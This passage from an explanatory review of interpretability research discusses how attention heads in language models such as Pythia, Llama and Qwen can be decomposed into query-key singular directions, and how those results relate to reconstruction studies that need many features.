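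This count is lenient because it uses the smallest set of terms whose sum reaches the total. For example, terms of 3, 2 and −3 add up to 2, so the count is one even though all three terms are large. A separate measure of how concentrated the terms are provides better evidence. Concentration increased during Pythia's training and disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values. The concentration therefore depends on the vectors' actual directions, but Franco and colleagues acknowledge that these could partly reflect directions common to most activations instead of individual features.

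Unlike an SAE on the output, this method shows which directions in the residual stream made the head attend, and it takes almost no compute. But it doesn't provide examples that would help to name those directions, as an SAE does, so someone still has to work out what each one represents. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid the naming problem by choosing the feature first, which means they can find only features that someone has thought to look for. They compare queries with two sets of keys, one that matches the query on the chosen feature and one that doesn't, and apply a singular value decomposition to the difference. In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, this identified directions for categories of objects. Their method also measures how much of an attention score remains unexplained.

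The small number of singular vectors seems to conflict with two other results. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reproduce whole attention patterns from one-dimensional query features, each paired with one key feature. They struggled to reach a normalised error of 0.25 without using too many features, and about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. In He et al.'s experiments, Lorsa became much less accurate when its queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads.

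The results may be compatible, because Franco and colleagues explained attention to selected tokens in one task, while the other two groups had to reproduce a layer's behaviour on ordinary text. A head could use a few directions on any one prompt but nearly all of them over a large dataset. Its attention to a particular token could then be explained briefly, but a complete description of the head would still be long.
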